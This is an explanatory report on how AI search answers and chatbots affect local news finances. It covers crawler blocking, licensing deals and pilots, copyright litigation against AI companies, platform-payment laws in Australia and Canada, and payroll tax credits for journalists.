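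Google's *Search generative AI control* explains how a site can opt out of AI Overviews and AI Mode. The site usually disappears from both within a few days, and Google doesn't use its pages to write those answers. Google promises not to count the choice against the site in ordinary results. Owners can set the control separately for each folder, so a newspaper could withhold its investigations and leave its events listings in. The control does not cover training, which publishers refuse through Google-Extended. In Britain, the CMA also requires Google to let publishers opt out of "fine-tuning", the further training of an existing model, according to Search Engine Roundtable.

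Sites that opt out of Google's AI search features may lose more than the links inside the answers. Southern (2026) notes in *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* that Top Stories, Google's selection of current news, has begun to appear inside AI Overviews. One analyst believes sites that opt out will lose their place there too, but Google has not confirmed this.

### What happened to sites that blocked

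The best evidence on blocking comes from the first wave, before AI Overviews. About 75% of the 30 large news sites that Zhao and Berman studied blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point, starting in mid-2023. Fewer than 60% of the 500 largest news sites blocked AI crawlers, compared with fewer than 10% of the biggest retailers.

Because publishers blocked AI crawlers at different times, the researchers could use staggered difference-in-differences, which works like the comparison of English and German Wikipedia. The method compares the change in a site's visits after it blocks them with the change over the same weeks at sites that had not yet blocked them or never did.

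Weekly visits were about 7% lower within six weeks of blocking in each of the Similarweb, Semrush and Comscore datasets. Similarweb's figures may include some bot visits, which blocking would reduce automatically. Comscore records only real households' browsing, but its panel is small, and its margin of error runs from a 14% fall to a 2% rise.

Zhao and Berman offer two explanations. Chatbots may mention a blocked outlet less often, so fewer people think of visiting it directly. Blocking also removes the links that AI answers would have shown readers. Zhao and Berman favour the first explanation because chatbots sent publishers very few visitors at the time. But blocking a training crawler does not affect what a model has already learned from an outlet's articles, so six weeks seems a short time for mentions to fall.

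Something else may therefore have caused part of the decline, though the paper reports three checks for other causes. Falling traffic did not predict which sites would block. Randomly chosen blocking dates produced no comparable fall, and 19 of the 24 sites that blocked changed nothing else in their robots.txt files around that time.

The estimate also loses statistical significance after about 20 weeks, and it may not apply to small publishers such as local weeklies. For sites ranked 101st to 500th, the estimated effect was a 2% rise, with a margin of error from a 9% fall to a 14% rise. The study is fairly good evidence that blocking did not increase visits to large publishers, and weaker evidence that it reduced them.

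### Why one refusal rarely removes the answer

A publisher that opts out withholds its own page, but AI answers can still draw the same facts from other sites. Google warns on its help page that content from other sites will still appear in AI answers and "may appear similar to yours". In the Canadian audit of chatbots, paywalls made little difference for much the same reason.

Suppose each outlet that carries a story has a 75% chance of blocking AI crawlers, like the large sites in Zhao and Berman's sample, and decides independently. If only one outlet has the story, an AI company can find an unblocked version 25% of the time. The chance rises to 68% with four outlets and 94% with ten. The fire station story had four versions by breakfast, including one on an AI-written site, which is especially unlikely to block crawlers because its owner wants visits from Google.

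Local papers are in a better position than national ones to withhold their stories from AI companies, because they are often the only source. In the French data, only a fifth of local papers' documents covered events that several outlets reported. A weekly that blocks crawlers could keep many of its stories out of AI answers until someone rewrites them. Automated newsletters and websites now do that rewriting cheaply, which weakens this advantage.

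### Ways of selling access

The largest known sums come from private deals between one AI company and one publisher. The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported that OpenAI's 2024 deal with News Corp could be worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for using OpenAI's technology. The Journal also reported that Amazon pays the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. Most other terms are confidential.

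Smaller publishers can sell licences through a marketplace. More than a dozen companies now offer services such as detecting crawlers, selling access and sharing out revenue, according to Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026). They include the start-ups TollBit and ProRata, as well as Cloudflare and Microsoft.

Cloudflare's version charges AI crawlers for each page they fetch, at a price the publisher sets. When a crawler requests a page, Cloudflare returns a "payment required" code and the price. If the crawler's owner has agreed to pay, the crawler repeats the request and receives the page, and Cloudflare collects the money for the publisher.

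A group of publishers and web companies launched a standard called Really Simple Licensing in September 2025. It lets a site put licence terms in its robots.txt file, including a price per crawl or per answer. Its backers also set up a collective to negotiate for its members, modelled on the societies that collect royalties for songwriters. Companies can ignore the terms, just as they can ignore robots.txt.

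### Google's two payment pilots

Google's News AI pilot licenses articles for AI features. By October 2026 it included about 400 publications, according to Google's *400 publications are now partnering with us on our News AI pilot* (2026). These include CNN, Axios and the Financial Times, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CNN, Axios and other publishers join Google’s AI news program* (2026). Google has not published what it pays.

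Google's AI contribution pilot pays publishers according to how much a page contributes to an AI answer. Davies and Guaglione (2026) call this "pay-per-value" in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*. The pilot covers about 100 publishers, according to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*. Schwartz (2026) quotes the amounts from that article in *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue*. One early participant earns more than $1 million a year, another received $50,000 to $60,000 in its first few months, and some smaller sites earned less than $1,000 over several months. For several small and midsize sites, the payments were less than 0.1% of advertising revenue.

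Google pays only for pages that shape the answer while the model is writing it, not for pages it uses to confirm a fact afterwards or merely links to. If the model wrote its fire station answer from the regional website's version and then linked to the newspaper, the newspaper would get no money for its reporter's work.

Digiday's *The Rundown* reports that Google had earlier told British lawmakers it would pay for access to articles but not for training on them, and would not accept that AI Overviews called for payment. Its position seems to have shifted by June 2026, when it was reportedly seeking broader rights from publishers, including permission to train on their work, according to MediaPost's *Google Looks To Reportedly Broaden Publisher Licensing Deals* (2026).

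### What decides the price

An AI company will pay no more for a source than the value its answers would lose without it. Suppose answers about one town are worth $10,000 a year to the company, and two local outlets report the same facts. Once the company has a licence from one, the other adds nothing, so the outlets undercut each other and the price falls towards zero. If they negotiate together, the company must pay them or lose the $10,000. This is the main argument for collectives, and also explains why a publisher with many titles gets better terms.

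The least a publisher will accept for a licence depends on what it gains by refusing. If AI answers will carry the facts anyway, refusing brings back few visits and loses the links, so a small paper might reasonably accept almost no payment. The new UK opt-out from Google's AI search should help a little, because the CMA thinks it strengthens publishers' position in negotiations with Google, according to MediaPost's *Google Gives U.K. Publishers A Way To Opt Out Of AI Search* (2026).

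Google's contribution pilot offers some evidence that scarce information earns more. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely* that subjects with keen audiences and little competing coverage, such as anime and gaming, tend to do better. Local news also has little competing coverage, but far fewer people ask about it. In the fire station example, if an AI company paid one cent per answer and all 30,000 residents of the town asked about the closure once, the newspaper would earn $300, which is less than the $389 the story cost.

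The unit of payment also affects how well a licence supports original reporting. A lump sum for an archive is predictable, but it gives a paper no reason to report new stories unless the contract also covers future work. With a charge per crawl, new stories earn money, but an AI company can fetch a page once and use it in hundreds of answers. A rewritten article also earns as much per crawl as the original, so the owner of an AI-written site could sell crawls of other people's reporting. Payment per answer follows use most closely, but only the AI company can measure that use. Participants in Google's pilot told The Information that they did not know how Google calculated their payments, which rose and fell from month to month without explanation.

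### What a small paper could earn

The example web-only site has 5,000 page views a day and earns $91,250 a year from advertising. TollBit counted one AI bot visit for every 31 human visits to its customers' sites in the last quarter of 2025. At that rate, the site would get about 58,900 AI crawls a year if each page view counted as a visit, which exaggerates the total. The table assumes that every crawler pays one cent per crawl, the price OpenAI charges developers for an entire web search.

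For a licence, the table uses $25 million, the upper figure for Amazon's deal with the New York Times. The newspaper's site had 6.73 billion visits in 2023, according to the Similarweb data in Zhao and Berman's study, so this works out to about 0.37 cents a visit.

| Basis of payment | Income a year | Share of a reporter's cost ($93,300) |
|---|---|---|
| Per answer, at 0.1% of advertising revenue | $91 | 0.1% |
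| Per crawl, at one cent | $589 | 0.6% |
| Licence, at the New York Times' rate per visit | $6,800 | 7% |

The per-crawl income would pay for about twelve hours of a reporter's time. The site would have to charge about 11 cents a crawl to make up for the $6,300 a year it loses to AI Overviews, and $1.58 a crawl to pay for a reporter. An AI answer that used three pages at 11 cents each would cost 33 cents in access fees, several times what it costs to search the web and write the text, so AI companies would probably look for cheaper sources.

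The volume of crawling could grow much faster than the price. TollBit's ratio of AI visits to human visits was 1 to 200 at the start of 2025 and rose more than sixfold within the year. If it rose another tenfold, the site would earn $5,890 at one cent a crawl, still about a sixteenth of the cost of a reporter. Many crawlers do not pay, and Google, which does most to reduce search visits, runs its own payment schemes instead.

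The licence income would slightly exceed the site's loss from AI Overviews, but it is the least realistic figure for a small paper. The New York Times can afford a long lawsuit, and people recognise its name in an AI answer. Nobody has offered a small weekly the same rate.

### Who gets paid

Brookings describes local papers, regional broadcasters and ethnic media as "effectively absent" from the licensing market. The known deals mostly support this, but papers owned by big chains are a partial exception. Hearst's 2024 agreement with OpenAI covers more than 40 newspapers, including the Houston Chronicle. In 2025 Gannett, now USA Today Co., licensed USA Today and more than 200 local papers to the AI search company Perplexity. In both cases the money goes to the parent company, which need not spend it on reporters. USA Today Co. was among the chains that made severe layoffs in late summer 2026.

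Independent owners with five papers or fewer, who accounted for half of the newspaper closures in the 2025 count, have no comparable deals. Many of them can join licensing marketplaces and collectives, but there is no public evidence that any of these has yet paid a local newsroom enough to hire anyone.

Even publishers with licensing deals have lost visits. Brookings reports that readers at first clicked on these publishers' links in AI answers at a much higher rate than on links to other publishers. By the last quarter of 2025 that advantage had almost disappeared, as click-through rates from AI services fell sixfold. Rates for publishers without deals were still lower, but had fallen by a smaller proportion.

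### Who collects the tolls

The Brookings article argues that the licensing market is putting publishers in a "double bind". AI answers from companies such as Google and Microsoft reduce visits to publishers' sites, so publishers need licensing income, and the same companies increasingly run the systems that pay it. The independent start-ups may not stay independent, because most depend on venture capital and a large technology company could buy them. The article compares this with online advertising, where publishers came to rely on Google's tools and a court later found that Google held an illegal monopoly. The article is based on a report that its author co-wrote for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. Brookings discloses donations from Google and Microsoft.

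The companies building these systems reply that publishers could not collect anything without them. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, argues that a market for content needs scarcity, which is why his company blocks AI crawlers by default. Google says its control gives website owners more choice and that its AI features help people find websites.

Cloudflare's argument is convincing on enforcement. A network that serves many sites can identify disguised crawlers and invoice a dozen AI companies, which a weekly with two reporters can't do. But the argument doesn't address the risk that, once publishers depend on the network, it could raise its fee or favour AI companies that are also its customers. Brookings gives no figures for the fees that intermediaries charge, so it is hard to judge how serious this problem already is.

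For a small paper, an intermediary's fee matters less than the price charged for crawling. If an intermediary kept 30% of the example site's crawl income, the paper would lose $177 a year. The same share of the New York Times's Amazon deal would be $7.5 million, enough to pay for 80 reporters at the cost per reporter used here.

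## Copyright rulings and laws that make platforms pay

How much an AI company will pay for a licence depends partly on what it may lawfully do without one. US law allows a lot, because copyright protects a newspaper's wording but not the facts it uncovers. Publishers have asked US courts to limit this freedom, so far with little success in cases about AI answers. Australia and Canada have passed laws that push platforms to pay for news whether or not they infringe copyright.

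### Facts and wording

In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), a case about listings copied from a phone book, the US Supreme Court held that copyright protects originality, not the work of compiling the listings, and that facts are not original to anyone. Once a newspaper reports that the fire chief opposed the closure, anyone else may report it too. The newspaper owns its reporter's sentences and, to some extent, her choice and ordering of material.

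An AI answer that restates the vote and the memo in new words probably doesn't infringe copyright, but one that follows the article closely might. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled against Comline, a company that sold English abstracts of Japanese newspaper articles, because most of the abstracts followed the originals almost line by line. In the Canadian audit of chatbots, more than half of the answers could replace the article, but copyright might apply only to the roughly one in ten that copied it or followed it closely.

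AI companies also copy whole articles internally to train models or write answers. This normally infringes copyright unless it is fair use, a defence under which judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original.

### The "hot news" doctrine

US law once gave news agencies some protection for the facts themselves. During the First World War, the International News Service copied war reports that its rival, the Associated Press (AP), had posted on bulletin boards or printed in early East Coast editions. It telegraphed the reports to its own customers, and the time difference let papers in the West print them as early as AP's members.

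The Supreme Court ruled for AP in 1918. The majority agreed that nobody had a property right in the news that applied against the public, but held that a competitor could not sell AP's news while it was still fresh. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that courts were poorly equipped to set the limits of such a right and should leave it to legislatures.

A 1938 decision on the powers of federal courts took away the ruling's force, and the doctrine survives only in the law of a few states, chiefly New York. A federal appeals court narrowed it further in 1997, when the National Basketball Association failed to stop Motorola from sending live scores to pagers. A publisher now has to show that it spent money gathering the information, that the information loses value quickly, that the defendant is free-riding, that the two compete directly, and that the free-riding would seriously threaten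 the existence or quality of the publisher's product. In 2011 the same court let the website Theflyonthewall.com keep publishing investment banks' stock recommendations, partly because it gathered them itself and credited the banks.

The fire station newspaper could probably meet the conditions about cost, freshness and free-riding. It would struggle to prove that an AI answer threatens its existence, because AI Overviews seem to reduce a large news site's visits by only about 5%.

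Judge Sidney Stein, who hears the combined copyright cases against OpenAI in a New York federal court, has already rejected claims of this kind. In April 2025 he dismissed the newspapers' misappropriation claims for good, according to the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein issues opinion rejecting most of OpenAI's motion to dismiss claims* (2025). That December he ruled that federal copyright law also overrides the digital publisher Ziff Davis's state-law claim that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself from the publisher's articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis' Copyright Lawsuit* (2025).

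### The New York Times and other publishers against OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. The Times and the other news publishers in the combined case now claim infringement of 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). Both sides have asked Judge Stein for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, and he had not ruled by early November 2026.

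OpenAI argues that training serves a different purpose from informing readers, because its models learn patterns of language and facts from articles. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) reports the publishers' reply that the models also deliver news to readers, and that OpenAI and Microsoft's own experts admit the models did not need news articles to learn general skills. The US Justice Department has told the judge, who does not have to follow its view, that training on copyrighted texts shouldn't expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*.

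In 2025, two California rulings on books favoured AI companies, with limits. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that Anthropic could train on books it had bought but not on pirated copies. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta but said that authors with better evidence might have won.

OpenAI has strong evidence that its models rarely repeat articles word for word. In its *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), OpenAI says its expert found 24 verbatim passages from the publishers' works in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. The longest passage that either side's experts found in real conversations was 43 words. This is weak evidence about harm to reporting, because a chatbot's answer can replace a visit to a news site without copying any sentences from it.

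OpenAI also hired the economist Avi Goldfarb, who used data on individuals to test whether starting to use ChatGPT changed how often they visited the publishers' sites. He found no effect. OpenAI says the publishers' experts criticised his method but offered no analysis of their own that showed a loss. His result doesn't conflict with the experiment on AI Overviews, because that experiment tested a Google product. His finding may not hold for small papers that readers don't know by name.

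Publishers could also argue that AI harms them by flooding the market with competing articles, which lawyers call market dilution. According to experts in Law360's *News Orgs Need To Show AI Uses More Than Just Facts*, publishers must show either dilution or use of their actual prose. Dilution would be hard to prove if readers elsewhere spend as little time on AI-written sites as readers in France do.

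The dispute over using current articles in chatbot answers matters more for original reporting than the one over training, because a model can't learn about today's council vote from last year's articles. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT reads current pages only to extract facts, and that publishers gave implied permission for this. The publishers respond that they objected through their terms of use, by blocking crawlers and by suing. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief that takes neither side. It considers training probably fair use, but not fetching pages and reproducing them in answers.

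In April 2025 Judge Stein dismissed a claim by the nonprofit Center for Investigative Reporting that ChatGPT's "abridgments" of its articles infringed copyright. He found that the summaries shared only facts with the articles and differed in "style, tone, length, and sentence structure", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025). Another judge in the same court, Colleen McMahon, let a similar claim against the AI company Cohere go ahead in November 2025. She held that publishers including Advance Local, which owns regional newspapers, had plausibly alleged that Cohere's summaries were too close to their articles. The parties were still exchanging evidence in June 2026, according to Law360's *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies*.

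Stein's ruling in the Ziff Davis case also weakened the legal force of robots.txt. US law forbids getting around technical locks on copyrighted works, but he held that the file's instructions to bots are not such a lock. A publisher can still point to the file as proof that it refused permission.

If the publishers win and the court accepts their argument that damages should be counted per article, the usual legal minimum of $750 a work could come to $8.1 billion for 10.8 million works. Only publishers that had sued and had registered their articles with the US Copyright Office in time would receive that money.

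More local papers have therefore sued too. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) lists suits against OpenAI by USA Today Co., the Seattle Times, Newsday and more than 30 local publishers that together own 400 titles. The Brazilian newspaper Folha ended its suit by signing a deal with OpenAI, so a lawsuit can also be a way to negotiate. Rights holders filed eight new AI copyright suits in November 2026, according to *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026), published by the Copyright Alliance, which lobbies for them.

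### Suits over AI Overviews

Publishers have challenged Google's AI Overviews mainly under antitrust law. They say Google uses its power in search to make them supply articles for answers that compete with them. Judge Amit Mehta, who ruled in 2024 that Google held an illegal monopoly in search, has dismissed three of these suits.

Two local publishers brought one of the antitrust suits against Google. They were Helena World Chronicle in Arkansas and Mississippi's Emmerich Newspapers, which has 22 news websites. They argued that they supply Google's search index or, alternatively, buy its search traffic. Judge Mehta writes in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* that neither theory "holds water", so the publishers had no standing to sue over the search market. He also found that they had not plausibly alleged that Google has monopoly power in online news,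 according to Law360's *Google Defeats News Publishers' Antitrust Suit Over AI Tools* (2026).

On September 30, 2026, Mehta dismissed suits against Google by Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, and by the education company Chegg. The companies argued that Google had in effect promised them visits in return for free access to their pages. Mehta replied that "an expectation is not an agreement" (Bryant, 2026, *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*). He expressed some sympathy for publishers but suggested that Congress or regulators might be better suited to address the problem (Rao, 2026, *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*).

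### When free training beats full copyright

*Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2024), by the University of Toronto economist Joshua Gans, examines which copyright rule would leave the public better off. It assumes there are many creators and one AI company, and that they can't negotiate licences in advance because an AI model trains on too many works. Each creator decides how much to invest in quality before knowing how much business AI will take. Once the AI model exists, the probability that its users can reproduce a given work without paying for it averages *h* across all works.

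Under full copyright, the AI company trains without the works and creators keep all their customers. Under free training, the AI gets better, but creators' reward for quality falls by the fraction *h*. With Gans's example formulas, the quality of their work falls by the same fraction, and free training is the better rule if training on the works raises the AI's quality by more than *h*²/8.

| Average probability of reproduction, *h* | Quality of creators' work, relative to full copyright | Improvement in AI that makes free training better |
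|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 0.5% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 2% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 4.5% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 8% |

Such small improvements are enough because, in these formulas, AI is worth eight times as much to the public as all the creators' work. People who wouldn't have paid for a work also gain from a free copy. Gans counts only what readers would pay, so the model leaves out the wider benefits of reporting, such as the reforms that followed the News & Observer's series on probation. Including them would make the model favour copyright more.

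Gans prefers a compromise in which AI companies could train on everything, but a creator whose losses passed a threshold could claim the lost profits afterwards. If the threshold is low, creators invest almost as much as under full copyright, and the AI company loses no data. The scheme works only if the AI company can afford the damages and the losses can be measured cheaply. The example web-only site loses about $6,300 a year to AI Overviews, which would cover little legal work.

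The model covers training but not answers that draw on current pages, for which Gans thinks licences may be practical. It also gives copyright more power over news than it really has, since an AI answer could repeat the facts under either rule. OpenAI quotes court briefs by 20 people and groups, including Gans, in its support.

### A market with one buyer

Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani argue in *Market Design for AI* (2026) that strong property rights would fail to produce the socially best quality even if licensing cost nothing to arrange. In their model, several creators each produce an imperfect answer to the same question, and their errors can overlap. Better answers cost more to produce. One AI company buys the answers at a single price per unit of quality and combines them. Nobody creates anything if the company can use the answers for free, but if it must pay, the combined quality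 is still exactly half the socially best level.

A simple version shows where the half comes from. Suppose *N* outlets each produce quality *k* at a cost of *k*²/2, and a unit of combined quality is worth $1. Combined quality is *Nk*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*), and society does best when each outlet chooses

*k* = 1/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

An outlet offered a price *p* per unit of reporting produces *k* = *p* units. To get more, the company has to raise the price of every unit, including those it could already buy, so it stops at half the best level. With ten outlets and no overlap in their reporting, it pays 50 cents a unit. When the overlap *ρ* is 0.5, it pays 9 cents, because each outlet adds little that the others lack. A local paper with an exclusive story is closer to the 50-cent case.

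Overlap lowers both the price and the level of quality that would be best for society. In this version, quality would be half the best level even with no overlap, because there is only one buyer. Several AI companies competing for licences should pay more.

Farboodi and colleagues also find an "originality penalty". When creators share a common bias or convention to different degrees, the most original ones cut the quality of their work by almost half compared with the social optimum, while conventional ones hardly cut it.

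One proposal is a regulated version of a licensing collective. AI companies would pay it a large fixed fee for access and a small fee based on volume. The collective would keep a small share of what each creator's work earned to fund a bonus that rises with originality and production cost. The design is preliminary and assumes that the collective knows how original each work is. That would be hard to judge in news, where a rewritten story can contain entirely new sentences. The model also assumes that creators sell only to the AI company. Newspapers also earn money from readers and advertisers, so real reporting would not vanish even if AI companies paid nothing for it.

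### Making platforms pay in Australia and Canada

Under Australia's bargaining code, a law that took effect in March 2021, the government can designate a platform, which must then negotiate payments to news publishers. If they can't agree, each side names a sum and an arbitrator picks one of the two, which discourages extreme offers. Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week before the law passed. It and Google then signed enough deals that the government never designated either of them. Rod Sims, who led the competition regulator at the time, estimated that the deals were worth more than A$200 million a year.

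Most of the deals' terms are secret, so it is not known how much of the money paid for reporters. Facebook's owner, Meta, announced in March 2024 that it would not renew its deals. Platforms could escape Australia's bargaining code by removing news, so in December 2024 the government announced a successor, the News Bargaining Incentive. It would charge large search and social media companies whether or not they carry news, and reduce the charge for those that pay publishers. If each dollar paid to publishers cut the charge by A$1.50, for example, a company facing a A$30 million charge could eliminate it by paying publishers A$20 million.

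Canada's Online News Act, passed in June 2023, works in a similar way. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, rising with inflation, in return for an exemption from individual bargaining. At the earlier estimate, that would pay for roughly 770 reporters if publishers spent it all on hiring. The rules limit private broadcasters to 30% of the money and the public broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada to 7%, which leaves 63% for newspapers and online outlets. Payments depend on how many hours an outlet's journalists work, which rewards reporting more directly than paying for clicks or links.

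Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada in August 2023. The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group led by Bridgman and Owen, found a year later that Canadian outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on the two platforms and 43% of their engagement across all social media. About 30% of local outlets that had been active on social media had become inactive. Engagement means likes, comments and shares, so these figures don't show how much income or reporting the outlets lost. But they suggest that small outlets found it hard to reach those readers elsewhere.

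AI answers mostly fall outside these laws. Canada's rules cover large search and social media services, so they probably don't apply to a company that offers only a chatbot. Google's payment is a fixed sum, so it doesn't grow if AI Overviews use more articles or send publishers fewer readers. The Australian incentive, as announced, would cover Google and Meta but not a stand-alone chatbot company.

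### Competition measures in Britain and the European Union

Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, gave Google "strategic market status" in search in October 2025. This lets the CMA set rules for Google's conduct and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking them. Google's opt-out from AI answers resulted from this process, but it doesn't guarantee publishers payment.

The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December 2025 into whether Google uses publishers' work in AI Overviews and AI Mode without fair payment, and whether publishers can refuse only by giving up search visits. Since 2019, EU law has given press publishers a right to charge online services that reuse their articles, though not for links, very short extracts or mere facts. France's competition authority fined Google €250 million in March 2024 for breaking promises about how it would negotiate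 over this right. Among other things, it found that Google had trained its chatbot on press articles without telling the publishers.

### Objections to compelled payment and wider rights

Critics say these schemes favour large publishers. In Australia, Facebook signed deals with the largest media companies but declined to make them with the public broadcaster SBS and the academic news site The Conversation. Canada's formula pays the most to the biggest newsrooms, and an outlet normally needs at least two journalists to qualify, which excludes many start-ups. Collective bargaining can help smaller publishers. Country Press Australia, an association of regional newspapers, won deals with Google and Facebook for its members, as the model of overlapping creators would predict.

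Payment per link would be worse for original reporting because, like payment per crawl, it would pay as much for rewritten articles as for the originals. It would also make a search result with a link more expensive to show than an AI answer without one.

Platforms may also stop carrying news, as Meta did in Canada. An AI company could drop only the publishers that ask for money and take the same facts from a free source. A charge that applies whether or not a company carries news removes the incentive to drop it, but works more like a tax than a payment for use.

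Wider copyright could hamper reporters. A reporter covering a fire station may need fair use to quote the chief's memo, because a US city can own the copyright in its documents. The Pulitzer Prize-winning journalist Ron Suskind joined one of the briefs that support fair use for AI training. An exclusive right to report facts would cause more trouble. If the first outlet to report a council member's reasons could stop others from repeating them, it could delay a radio station's bulletin, and a large chain could use the same right against a weekly that followed up its story.

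## Subsidies for reporting

Suppose the fire station town's newspaper spends $93,300 a year on its council reporter. Her stories earn the paper $80,000 and are worth another $40,000 to residents who never pay for them, for example because her coverage lowers the council's borrowing costs. Their total value of $120,000 exceeds her cost, but the paper loses $13,300 a year by keeping her. A $15,000 subsidy would make it profitable to keep her, whether the shortfall came from Craigslist, the price of newsprint or AI.

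The subsidy has to be larger if AI answers reduce what the paper earns from her work. If those earnings fall to $75,000, the paper's loss grows to $18,300 and $15,000 no longer covers it, although the town gains as much as before. The result is similar in the model of information collapse, where a subsidy covering a quarter of outlets' costs exactly offsets a rise in the intermediated share from 0.2 to 0.4. A $15,000 subsidy covers about 16% of a reporter's cost, so it offsets a rise to only about 0.33.

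Pearce, who has worked on California's subsidy for journalists' jobs, warns that public money for reporters' jobs also supplies AI companies with facts they don't pay for, so taxpayers indirectly subsidise those companies too.

### Why the money should follow wages

Cheap AI text makes it risky to subsidize outlets by the article. At $5 an article, a reporter who writes one story each working day would bring in $1,200 a year. An operator whose software produces articles for 6.2 cents each could post a thousand a day and collect $1.8 million a year. Paying a fixed sum per outlet has the same weakness, since the people behind French AI-written sites run about 50 each. Paying by page view would work better, but AI-written sites in France get about 5% as many views as news sites and would collect a similar share of the subsidy.

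Wages are harder to fake than articles. The California Franchise Tax Board's *Local News Outlet Refundable Tax Credit* describes a credit that starts in 2027 and gives employers up to $20,000 for a full-time journalist paid at least $35,000 a year. A website that hired someone for a full year just to collect the credit would lose at least $15,000. But full-time work means 30 hours a week for more than 26 weeks, so someone who worked 27 weeks at that annual rate would seem to qualify, for wages of about $18,200, which is less than the maximum credit.

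The credit also doesn't guarantee original reporting. California counts people who edit or publish local news as journalists, and a sole proprietor can qualify. The owner of an automated newsletter who makes $35,000 a year from it could therefore claim $20,000 if the state accepted AI summaries as "original news coverage". But applicants must name their owners, carry media liability insurance and publish a corrections policy, which should deter anonymous operators.

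### Payroll tax credits

Most of the recent programmes are refundable tax credits. The employer subtracts the credit from its taxes, and the government pays any remainder in cash. This helps nonprofits and loss-making weeklies, which may owe too little tax to benefit otherwise.

| Programme | Credit per job | Yearly cost | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 35% of wages, up to C$29,750 | C$71 million for 2024 | At least two journalists independent of the owner |
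| New York | 50% of wages, up to $25,000; $5,000 per new job | Up to $30 million | $300,000 per business for existing jobs |
| Illinois | $15,000; $10,000 per new job | Up to $5 million | $150,000 per outlet, $250,000 per chain |
| California, from 2027 | $20,000 for the first five, $15,000 for others; $15,000 per new job | About $40 million | No cap |

Canada has gone furthest in subsidizing reporting. Its journalism tax credit dates from 2019, and 140 companies claimed it for 2024 (Hathout, 2026, *$6B for prospective broadcasting journalism tax credit was an ‘error’*). The credit covered just over 3,000 journalists, according to Geist (2026), or about C$23,700 per journalist on average. The November 2026 budget would keep the 35% rate through 2028 and open the credit to radio and television newsrooms. These changes would cost C$501 million over five years (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Ottawa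 boosts journalism tax credit by $501M, extends eligibility to broadcasters*).

Canadian publishers also receive about C$17,000 per journalist from Google under the Online News Act (Scire, 2026, *A government that 'gets it'*). Together, the two payments can cover 55% of a C$85,000 salary.

New York reserves half of its $30 million tax credit program for businesses with 100 or fewer employees in the state (Governor Kathy Hochul's Office, *Governor announces first-in-nation $30 million tax credit program to help news organizations*, 2026). Only commercial businesses can apply, which excludes nonprofit newsrooms (National Newspaper Association, *Funding available to support New York newsroom jobs*, 2026). In Illinois, nonprofits received 40% of this year's credits (Medill Local News Initiative, *A Cross Section of Illinois News Entities Get $4.3 Million from State*, 2026).

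The United States has no federal credit, although Congress nearly passed one during the pandemic, according to the Courier-Herald's *California trying to save local newsroom jobs, again*. The Local Journalism Sustainability Act of 2021 would have refunded half of a local journalist's first $50,000 in wages in the first year and 30% in each of the next four. The House passed a version as part of a larger spending bill, but the Senate never approved that bill.

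### What each added reporter costs the public

A payroll credit pays for jobs that would have existed anyway as well as for those it creates or saves. The public cost of each added reporter is the credit divided by the share of subsidised jobs that exist only because of it. A $15,000 credit would cost $30,000 per added reporter if half of the subsidised jobs existed only because of it, and $150,000 if a tenth did.

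| Share of subsidised jobs that the credit created or saved | Public cost per added reporter |
|---|---|
| 5% | $300,000 |
| 10% | $150,000 |
| 16% | about $93,300 |
| 30% | $50,000 |
| 50% | $30,000 |

At 16%, the government spends as much per added reporter as it would by paying her full cost. Below that share, hiring reporters directly would be cheaper.

Limited data from Illinois suggest a share near that line. Rebuild Local News' *Supporting Local Reporting in Illinois* reports that in 2025 the state paid out the full $4 million for existing jobs but only $260,000 of the $1 million for new ones, enough for 26 hires. If those were the only added jobs, each cost the state $164,000. If the credit also saved 26 jobs that owners would have cut, the cost per job falls to $82,000. But some of the 26 hires can't have been a response to the credit, because the state counted hires from January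 2024 and the law passed halfway through that year.

Publishers told Rebuild Local News, which helped design the law, that one year of help with a new salary was too little. A $10,000 credit leaves an outlet to pay $83,300 in the first year and the full $93,300 each year after. Most of the hiring money was still unclaimed in mid-2026.

The credit costs less per job saved over several years if newsrooms would otherwise keep shrinking. If they would cut 7% of their jobs each year, as US newspapers did before Medill's 2025 report, a $15,000 credit that stopped every cut would cost $214,000 per job saved in the first year, because it would subsidize every job but save only 7% of them. The number of jobs saved would grow each year, so the five-year average would fall to about $78,000 per job per year. If the credit only halved the rate of decline, that average would be about $148,000.

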